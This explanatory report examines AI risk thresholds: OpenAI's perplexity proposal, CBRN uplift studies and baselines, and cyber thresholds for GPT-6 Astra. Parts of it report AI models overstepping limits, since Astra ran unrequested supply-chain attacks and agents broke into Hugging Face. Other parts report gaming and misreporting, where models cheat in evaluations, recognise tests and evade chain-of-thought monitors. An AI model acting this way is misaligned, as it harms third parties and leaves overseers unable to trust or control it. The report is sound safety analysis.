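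A compute threshold doesn't account for better training methods, or for the gains from letting a finished model reason longer before it answers, since that computation happens after training. A developer could evade the threshold by stopping just short of it and putting more effort into better data or training methods. It could also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which might keep the small model's total compute below the threshold, depending on what the rule counts.

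### Capability tests

A capability test measures something closer to the harm. If a model can find and exploit a vulnerability in a realistic copy of a company's network, it could probably help an attacker do the same elsewhere. But the test doesn't show how many attackers would use the model or how well their targets would respond. The workshop's participants wanted tests designed for particular scenarios, and they welcomed more realistic tests, such as those the UK AI Security Institute runs on simulated networks called cyber ranges.

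Benchmarks also become less useful once models can solve nearly all the tasks, because the scores no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. A developer that wants a low score can choose unsuitable tests or make little effort to draw out the model's abilities. Some models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so a developer could get a misleadingly low score without intending to.

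### OpenAI's proposal of November 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another stand-in, perplexity, in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to A News, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman built on the idea in a post on 30 November.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. A model reads text as tokens, which may be words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Testers give it text from outside its training data and record the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. If that probability were always one half, the perplexity would be 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely options.

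OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, measured on its internal code. The score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7. Pachocki says that a model with a score of about 0.76, or a perplexity of about 2.1, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be.

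He proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to exceed it until they can understand and monitor their models better. Developers currently rely partly on systems that scan a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs of bad behaviour. He gives a successor to this method as one example of progress that might justify raising the limit.

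In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman similarly argue that the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor a model, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. They also want evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, because even a model with the right goals might be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it.

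Perplexity tracks the quality of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. One clear advantage over compute is that perplexity falls when a developer finds a more efficient training method. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, preferred it to compute alone for this reason, in a comment Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

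But perplexity misses much of what happens after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they were released almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity, the limit would have done little to restrain progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

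Equal improvements in perplexity may also differ in importance. No model can predict text perfectly, because some of it is inherently unpredictable, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Pachocki expects that as models approach this lower limit, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger gains in ability.

Comparing developers is also difficult. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article relaying a TechCrunch report, reports that developers train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, and that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its private code. Microsoft has shown that a comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies divide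 text in the same way. For developers that divide it differently, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring predictions per byte of text instead of per token.

A limit would also give developers a new reason to manipulate the score. They normally want low perplexity, but a developer near the limit would want it to look high, and making a model look worse is usually easier than making it better. The developer could exclude the kind of text that appears in the test from pretraining and teach the model that material later, or stop pretraining just short of the limit and improve the model by other means.

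The monitoring condition is relevant to whether a developer would notice a model evading control, but much less relevant to whether safeguards would stop a person from misusing a model that behaves as intended. A developer could also make a model look easier to monitor than it is by training it to write harmless-looking reasoning regardless of what it then does.

Perplexity is probably more useful as a filter, alongside compute, than as a measure of whether a risk is tolerable. OpenAI hasn't derived its proposed limit from an amount of harm. If nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a given perplexity score, a risk model can't connect the score to expected deaths. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date for one. Altman and Brockman's post leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments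 would play.

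## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

A model's abilities are easiest to link to an amount of harm in the case of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The main harm is deaths, which are countable. An attacker has to complete a few stages that specialists already understand, so testers can check how much a model helps at each one. Researchers can also estimate what people could do without the model by comparing volunteers who have it with volunteers who have only the internet.

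Defenders may also have less time to react. Raman and colleagues note that new physical defences against these weapons often cost more and take longer than a software patch against a cyberattack, so it may make sense to set a firm limit earlier for these weapons than for cyberattacks.

The probability of a disaster is much harder to estimate than the number of deaths. Raman and colleagues cite a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated that accidental releases from laboratories could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, killing up to 80 million people. If every such pandemic killed 80 million, expected deaths would range from about 6,000 to 143,000 a year. Critics also heavily contested the study's assumptions. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend measuring uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they have the model. Researchers can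 measure this without knowing how often anyone will attempt an attack.

### The developers' thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

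CB-2 concerns new weapons whose effects could be at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if it can replace the scarce experts whom a weapons programme would otherwise need. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

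OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels for biological and chemical capabilities. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they could do with 2021 tools. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without a person. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*), but it was still rating models by these levels at the end of October.

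Google DeepMind's framework, as Raman and colleagues described it in early 2025, also focused on help for non-experts and treated help for experts separately. It covered only biological attacks.

| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it | No baseline in the threshold's wording |
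| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Develop and use a new weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | The same team with the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process | No baseline in the threshold's wording |
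| Google DeepMind, early 2025 | Non-experts, with experts treated separately | Carry out a biological attack | Other widely available models could affect the security required |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds leave out radiological and nuclear weapons, although people usually discuss all four kinds together. One likely reason is that nuclear material is so hard to obtain that better instructions make less difference.

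The developers broadly agree on the lower threshold, which covers helping a novice make a known type of weapon. They have found the higher one harder to define. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. A later version covered assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, which records changes to companies' documents. Anthropic replaced that wording with the current version on 26 May 2026 and described the change as a clarification.

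The new wording seems to set a higher bar, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. Two weeks after the change, Anthropic published its system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it hadn't crossed CB-2. The same finding might have crossed a threshold about assisting such teams. Anthropic can reasonably reply that its real concern is a new pandemic, and that saving experts some time may not make one much more likely. But if a company redefines a threshold shortly before it judges a model against it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the change made the definition better or just more lenient.

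Anthropic's plans are also firmer for CB-1, the less dangerous of the two capabilities, than for CB-2. At CB-1, it plans to keep filters that block dangerous requests and answers, restrict who can use the model without them, and pay outsiders to find ways around its defences. At CB-2, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and to advise governments on detecting such threats early. It recommends that the whole industry go further at CB-2 and secure models even against well-funded attackers, roughly at the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation. But Anthropic won't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone, arguing that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

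### How an uplift study works

Researchers begin an uplift study by choosing the kind of attacker they are worried about. They recruit volunteers with little training in the field if they are worried about novices, but need people with much more training if they are worried about a state programme. They then divide the volunteers into two groups with the same task and internet access, and give only one group the AI model.

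Meta ran a study of this kind before it released Llama 3. Teams wrote plans for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored each plan across four stages of an attack for scientific accuracy, detail, ability to avoid detection and likelihood of success.

The uplift is the difference between the groups' results. If the internet-only group's plans averaged 40 out of 100 for accuracy and the plans of the group with the model averaged 52, the uplift would be 12 points. The researchers also need enough participants to tell such a difference from chance.

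If the model refuses most of the questions, a study measures its safeguards more than its abilities. Raman and colleagues therefore want testers to have a version that they don't need to jailbreak, and to be able to train it further on specialist material, as an attacker could with published weights. A search engine is a sensible baseline for novices, but trained scientists can also use textbooks and technical documents that aren't online, so a study of experts should probably give those to both the group using the model and the comparison group.

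The method suits CB-1 and High much better than CB-2 and Critical. Researchers can find plenty of novices, but they can't easily fill two groups with people capable of designing a new weapon. Anthropic thinks the world has only a few hundred of the relevant specialists. For new threats, developers therefore rely more on expert opinion.

In November 2026, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the usual safeguards and see whether simple, open-ended questions would produce dangerous ideas. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats, according to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). This is somewhat reassuring, but it is the judgement of two people who were deliberately imitating an attacker without specialist knowledge, and an expert attacker would ask better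 questions.

### The Berkeley rule

Raman and colleagues propose numbers in place of words such as "significantly" and "meaningful". Under their rule, a model poses an intolerable risk if it does any of the following at any relevant stage of an attack:

- raises the attacker's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points, assuming that the attacker makes the attempt
- raises the accuracy, completeness or another key quality of an attack plan by at least 25 points on a scale of 0 to 100
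- closes at least half the gap between a non-expert's performance and an expert's, as long as the rise is at least 10 points

The 25 points match a "yellow line" that Anthropic once used for accuracy. Anthropic's "red line" was the point at which a non-expert performed as well as an expert. Raman and colleagues chose a level near the yellow line to leave a margin of safety, especially for models with published weights, which the developer can't withdraw. They also argue that some thresholds should ignore a model's safeguards, because at the time of writing people could easily get around nearly all of them.

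Which condition applies depends on how a study reports its results, and this can change whether a model passes. Suppose novices score 20 on a test, experts score 60, and novices with the model score 42. The rise of 22 points is below the 25-point threshold, so the model would pass if testers reported only the increase in accuracy. But the rise is also more than half of the 40-point gap between novices and experts, so the model would fail if testers compared it with experts.

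### Testing the rule on an invented attack

Suppose an attack has four stages, and an attacker without AI has a 30% chance of getting through each. If success at one stage doesn't affect the next, the chance of completing the attack is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or 0.81%

Now suppose a model raises the chance at one stage to 55%, exactly enough to break the rule:

0.55 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0149, or 1.49%

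The large increase at one stage raises the attacker's overall chance of success by only about 0.7 percentage points, but that nearly doubles it. The rise is also more than three times the 0.2 points that the regulator would accept in the worked example above, so the rule isn't obviously too strict.

It can be too lenient, however, because it looks at each stage separately:

| Effect of the model | Largest rise at one stage | Overall chance before | Overall chance after | Breaks the 25-point rule? |
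|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises one stage from 30% to 55% | 25 points | 0.81% | 1.49% | Yes |
| Raises all four stages from 30% to 50% | 20 points | 0.81% | 6.25% | No |
| Raises one very hard stage from 1% to 20%, with the others at 30% | 19 points | 0.027% | 0.54% | No |

The rule allows a model to help moderately with every stage of the attack, which makes success almost eight times as likely, or to remove most of the difficulty from the hardest stage, which makes success 20 times as likely. When the chances of completing each stage multiply, the overall chance depends on the ratio by which each one rises, so raising one stage from 1% to 20% increases the overall chance far more than raising it from 30% to 55%.

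Raman and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. They advise testers to examine how a model's abilities combine with one another and with other AI systems, such as a specialised biology tool. They also acknowledge that the rule can be too strict, since it might be tolerable for a model to teach novices the theory if they had almost no chance of obtaining the necessary materials. They set the threshold low because nobody has reliable estimates of that chance.

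The obvious improvement would be to keep the 25-point rule as an alarm and add a limit on the combined effect across all stages. Testers would then need estimates for every stage, including those they can't safely test.

### A trial in a physical laboratory

Most uplift studies end with a written plan. In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues instead had 153 novices work in a physical laboratory, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without.

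On the main outcome, 5.2% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it. If the groups were nearly equal in size, that is about four people compared with five, so one more success in the AI group would have made the counts equal. The trial produced no evidence that AI turned novices into competent laboratory workers, but too few people succeeded for it to detect a modest benefit on this measure.

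A later estimate, based on people's results at the individual tasks, suggested that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

The range becomes much wider over several stages. If the same ratio applied to every stage of the invented attack, the overall chance of success would change from 0.81% as follows:

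| Effect at each stage | Chance at each stage | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times | 22% | 0.24% |
| 1.4 times | 42% | 3.1% |
| 2.62 times | 79% | 38% |

The middle estimate would raise each stage by only 12 points, well within the Berkeley rule, while making the attack nearly four times as likely to succeed. The highest estimate would break the rule at every stage. None of these figures is a forecast, because the laboratory tasks weren't an attack and the 30% starting point is invented, but they illustrate how much uncertainty a trial of 153 people leaves. The results from Hong and colleagues are fair evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models gave novices a dramatic advantage in the laboratory, but they don't prove that the models gave them none.

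The trial also can't show how much newer models help. No published trial of this kind appears to have used a model from 2026.

### Developers' ratings of newer models

In July 2025, when the models in the trial were current, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent High for biological and chemical capabilities as a precaution, without firm evidence that the system could give a novice the level of help that rating describes. The trial doesn't show that the rating was a mistake. OpenAI was deciding whether it could rule out serious uplift, and the trial wouldn't have ruled it out, because its results are consistent with the models doing anything from hindering participants to helping them a lot.

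Since then, developers have become more confident that their models reach the lower thresholds. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessment. One reason was that the model's specific, usable information could save even experts substantial time. This is strong evidence of the model's knowledge, but CB-1 is about what people with a basic background can do, which is different from saving experts time.

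OpenAI gave a High rating to GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that it released to approved organisations on 30 October 2026. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, and differs only in what it will answer and who may use it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, which OpenAI developed with Gryphon Scientific. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions, compared with 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI gave no credit for refusals, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.3%.

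Since the weights are identical, the 15-point gap can't come from a difference in knowledge. A tester with only the public version of GPT-6 Astra would have underestimated what the model knows. OpenAI tries to correct for this by also calculating a score that counts every refusal as correct. On that basis, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

After this correction, the model passed OpenAI's thresholds for High on three of four tests. OpenAI cautions that the tests measure specific abilities and don't fully assess whether a model could help cause biological harm. Unlike an uplift study, a set of questions has no comparison group, so it can show that a model knows a great deal about biology but not how much more an attacker would achieve with the model's help.

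OpenAI let GPT-Rosalind-6 answer more questions but restricted who could ask them. An organisation must show that it has a legitimate purpose and controls access, and qualified people must review the model's results before using them in experiments. The other version has the same dangerous knowledge, but OpenAI relies on refusals rather than vetting to protect it.

### Do written tests overstate the danger?

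Sceptics argue that someone with an attack plan is still far from being able to carry it out. A novice with excellent instructions may contaminate a sample, misread a result or fail to notice that an experiment has gone wrong. People learn much of this work by doing it, and they also need equipment and materials that a chatbot can't supply.

The evidence partly supports them. Raman and colleagues cite a RAND study in which models available in 2023 fell short when testers combined knowledge questions with tasks that measured whether an operation was feasible. They report that by early 2025, newer models knew as much biology and chemistry as people with doctorates but still gave only limited help with carrying out an attack. Hong and colleagues' results are consistent with this. A developer that estimated expected deaths directly from a high score on a written test would probably get a figure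 that was far too high.

But written tests can also understate what a model can do. Refusals lower the score, as they did for GPT-6 Astra, and so can too little effort by the testers or a model recognising that it is being tested. The drawback of practical trials is that they take months. Hong and colleagues published their results more than half a year after the models they tested came out, and by then developers had released more capable ones. A company that waited for a laboratory trial before adding safeguards would usually add them too late.

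The sceptics' argument also depends on people continuing to do the practical work. OpenAI had an outside company, Sequitur Research, test how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone in a simulation. According to the system card, which Turner quotes, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data. This would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The simulation assumed an advanced and well-equipped facility, which few attackers would have. OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet have a threshold for how much of this ability would be a concern.

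Written tests are therefore most useful as a first check. A model that does badly on them, even when it doesn't refuse and testers have tried hard to draw out its abilities, probably can't help much in a laboratory either. A high score is a reason to run a practical trial and to put safeguards in place during the trial. A precautionary rating like the one OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent fits this approach, provided that the company says the rating is a precaution and not a measurement.

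### Which baseline?

Uplift is measured against a baseline, so a developer can make a model look safer by comparing it with something more dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes comparing a model either with what people could do at a fixed date, such as 2023, or with everything available now, including other companies' AI models.

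The second approach allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of completing an attack in 2023, and the limit on uplift is 0.2 percentage points. Ten companies then release models one after another, each raising the novice's chance by 0.15 points over the previous model. Every model passes because each company compares its model only with the previous one, yet the novice's chance rises to 2.5%. With a fixed 2023 baseline, the second model would have exceeded the limit.

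Raman and colleagues consider this a slippery slope, and they are especially worried about published weights. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall downloaded copies. If each release of weights justified the next, the risk could only go up. They accept that a comparison with other AI models can be useful, but they don't think it should be the only comparison.

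Defenders of the moving baseline reply that a fixed one can put a careful developer at a disadvantage without making anyone safer. If people can already download a model that doubles a novice's chances, and a new model offers the same help, withholding the new model may not prevent any attacks, and the careful company would lose customers to a less careful one. The Forum adds that the world also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so a baseline from 2023 will gradually stop describing what attackers can do without AI.

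The developers' policies in mid-2025 reflected this disagreement. Meta counted only outcomes that people couldn't already achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. Microsoft looked for uplift beyond currently available tools, including models with published weights, and Amazon used a similar test based on public research and existing tools. Anthropic assessed what a model could do against a fixed 2023 baseline, but allowed itself to reconsider its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Even then, it promised to keep stronger safeguards than that competitor.

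OpenAI could relax its safeguards if another company had released a similarly capable model without comparable protection, but only after confirming that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It had to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

Separating the two decisions, as Anthropic did, seems the best answer. The capability assessment then records how far total risk has risen, even if a company decides it can't lower that risk by acting alone. However, a promise to be more careful than the least careful competitor is weak protection, because a company can keep it with safeguards only slightly better than none.

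A fixed baseline is also becoming harder to test. Volunteers with "only the internet" in 2026 will find AI-written pages and search engines that answer questions with AI, so the comparison group may get some of the same help as the group with the model. Researchers would then underestimate the uplift since 2021 or 2023, even if the policy specified the right date. They could block those tools. They could also compare new results with control groups from older studies, but differences in volunteers and tasks would make that comparison less reliable.

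## Cyberattacks and critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure is the systems that a society can't easily do without, such as electricity, water, hospitals, telephone networks and payments. US law defines it as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Because this definition depends on consequences, the same computer would count if it controlled a city's water pumps but not if it ran a hotel swimming pool.

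Unlike a pathogen, a cyberattack on infrastructure mostly harms people indirectly, by stopping a service they depend on. The harm therefore depends on which service fails, how many people lose it and how long the outage lasts.

### Which harm should a threshold count?

Deaths and economic damage are the obvious measures for a threshold. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites as a precedent, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. The Forum's own example of large-scale economic damage is tens of billions of dollars, at least ten times the figure in California's law.

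Both measures can miss a serious outage. In late November 2026, an AI-assisted attack hit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. Millions of benefit claimants still couldn't use many of its online services on the fifth day, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. An outage like this might kill nobody and cost far less than a billion pounds, but it could still leave people without money for food.

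It would probably be better for a threshold to specify both the number of people cut off and the length of the outage than to multiply them into person-days. Two million people losing a service for five days makes 10 million person-days, but so does 10 million people losing it for one day, or 100,000 people losing it for 100 days. If the service is electricity, a hospital with a day's fuel for its generator would get through the one-day outage but not the others. Each service should probably also have its own limits, because people can manage without a benefits website for much longer than without drinking water.

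### What the developers' thresholds refer to

Developers don't state their cyber thresholds in any of these units. According to the Forum, they typically assess whether a model could enable new attacks that get past current defences, or greatly reduce the expertise needed for a sophisticated attack.

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. A hardened system is one deliberately made difficult to attack, for example by fixing known flaws and removing unneeded functions.

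"Critical systems" are not necessarily critical infrastructure. OpenAI tested the first condition on a web browser and an operating system, which are critical only in that many organisations rely on them. The company comes closer to naming a harm in the scenarios it used to design safeguards. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a self-spreading attack through widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars.

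Other developers use different criteria. Google DeepMind refers to additional expected harm, as described earlier. Meta's 2025 framework covered a model that could automatically break into a well-protected company network. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyber operations as a subject to investigate but set no formal threshold. None of these documents specifies how many people would have to lose a service, or for how long.

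The Berkeley recommendation for cyberattacks is also qualitative, with no equivalent of the 25-point rule for weapons. Raman and colleagues advise developers to compare a model with an appropriate base case to distinguish "minimal" from "substantial" increases in risk. This leaves a lot to judgement. If a model cuts the time needed to find a flaw from a month to a week, the increase may be substantial for a criminal gang but minimal for a state intelligence agency with hundreds of staff.

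### Tests on single tasks

The simplest cyber tests are puzzles in which a model must break into a small program and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 27% of one such set in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By September 2026 OpenAI had retired these puzzles because its models could solve nearly all of them.

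In harder tests, a model must turn a known flaw into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one such test, which covered 41 flaws, but part of that score may come from memory. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled from its training data. OpenAI then built a test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On that test, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 53.5%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

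Flaws that testers plant are also much easier to find than real ones. The consultancy Booz Allen tested nine frontier models on a real, unseen flaw in a large piece of production software. All nine scored zero, although they had scored near the maximum on a planted flaw (The Next Web, *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*). A developer that measured only planted flaws would have judged all nine to be closer to a threshold than they were.

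### Simulated networks

An attacker who wants to shut down a company has to get through many stages, and a model that can solve each stage separately may not be able to link them. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) moved to simulated networks, called cyber ranges, because puzzles were too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

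One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 in May. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference. But Mythos Preview was the first model to complete any of AISI's ranges.

The network was small and weakly defended. AISI acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models faced no penalty for triggering alerts. These omissions could matter a great deal in a long attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team has a 3% chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each of 32 steps. The attacker would complete all 32 about 38% of the time (0.97^32). If the team's chance were 10% at each step, that figure would fall to about 3%, and a model that completes 6 out of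 10 undefended attempts would then succeed in about 2 out of 100.

The real figure could be higher, because a model might learn to trigger fewer alerts if they had consequences. The cyber range ignores alerts, so the result doesn't show whether the model could do this.

AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which can inflate their scores. It also found that scores understate what models can do under the usual caps on computing power, because models solve harder tasks when they can work for longer.

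An attacker who had broken into a waterworks' office network would still have to reach the machines that run the pumps, understand the physical process and get past the safety equipment. Although OpenAI includes industrial control systems in its scenarios, Astra's system card gives no separate test result for them. The evidence on whether Astra could cause a blackout or cut off a water supply is therefore mostly indirect.

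### GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, while still developing it, the company announced that it could not rule out this level of capability. It had reached that view the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Before establishing that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the company began monitoring everything it did as an agent and paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules.

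The designation followed on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Within 29 hours, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and used them to run its own code outside the browser's protections. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's defences, so they asked Astra to attack that release, which took another 12 hours. In a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

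Irregular, an outside security company, tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, including some involving browsers, phones and cloud databases, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easiest challenges and from 17% to 39% on those rated hard. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

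On a strict reading, this evidence doesn't quite meet the definition. Astra broke into many systems, but it's less clear that many of them were hardened, and "hardened" has no agreed test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, had already called the High threshold vague and said the Critical threshold sounded extremely high. OpenAI was probably still right to choose the higher rating. Its tests give only a lower bound on Astra's abilities, and a rating that is too low could leave hospitals and banks exposed, while the main harm from rating the model too high is inconvenience to customers.

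### The safeguards OpenAI judged sufficient

OpenAI planned for two dangers, misuse of Astra by criminals and attacks by Astra that nobody had requested. To prevent misuse, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added systems that detect and block them, and applied stricter rules to accounts it considered risky. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve. If an attacker made ten attempts, each with that same independent chance of getting past the model's refusals, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. The other safeguards therefore have to stop most of the harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse.

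OpenAI guarded against unauthorised attacks through training and through monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop its work. It also set traps in a simulated test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when its assigned task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But the monitors may be less reliable than before. The system card reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and can sometimes evade monitoring when testers tell it to.

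An internal advisory group reviewed the safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders decided that these "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard with no numerical threshold. Chief executive Sam Altman told reporters that Astra had also undergone a voluntary White House review and that officials requested no changes, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*.

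OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation. The general version will review code for weaknesses but refuse more advanced requests, such as writing a demonstration attack (The Indian Express, *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*). At first, only a small group of testers had access to the strongest cyber functions, with vetted defenders due to get it later. OpenAI warned that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

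"Critical" therefore meant a restricted release rather than no release. As with GPT-Rosalind-6, the restricted and general versions have the same underlying ability.

### What AISI found afterwards

On 28 September, AISI published results from a pre-release test of Astra. The test was a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (the systems that detect and block harmful activity) switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack, inserting malicious code into software that other people would then use. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

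Astra occasionally completed such attacks even after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit it to listed, local systems. It often asked for permission first. An automatic reply told it to use its own judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval.

Astra behaved far better than its predecessor in OpenAI's trap test but far worse in AISI's simulation. The most likely explanation is that the tests gave the model different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI had based its traps on the July incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of misconduct without avoiding others. AISI cautions that Astra may have acted differently because it recognised the simulation. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat a perfect score on one alignment test as evidence that the second danger is under control.

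AISI's next major result, on 1 December, came from Zero Energy, a much harder range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

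A typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and took about 15 hours. At that price, $10,000 would pay for 59 runs. Cheaper attempts can raise the expected harm even if each one is no more likely to work.

The models received a goal and nothing else, then ran experiments and built their own tools. That is close to the second condition in OpenAI's definition, and it makes the September designation look better founded than it did at the time. But there are several reasons for caution, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) sets out:

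- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
- The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion.
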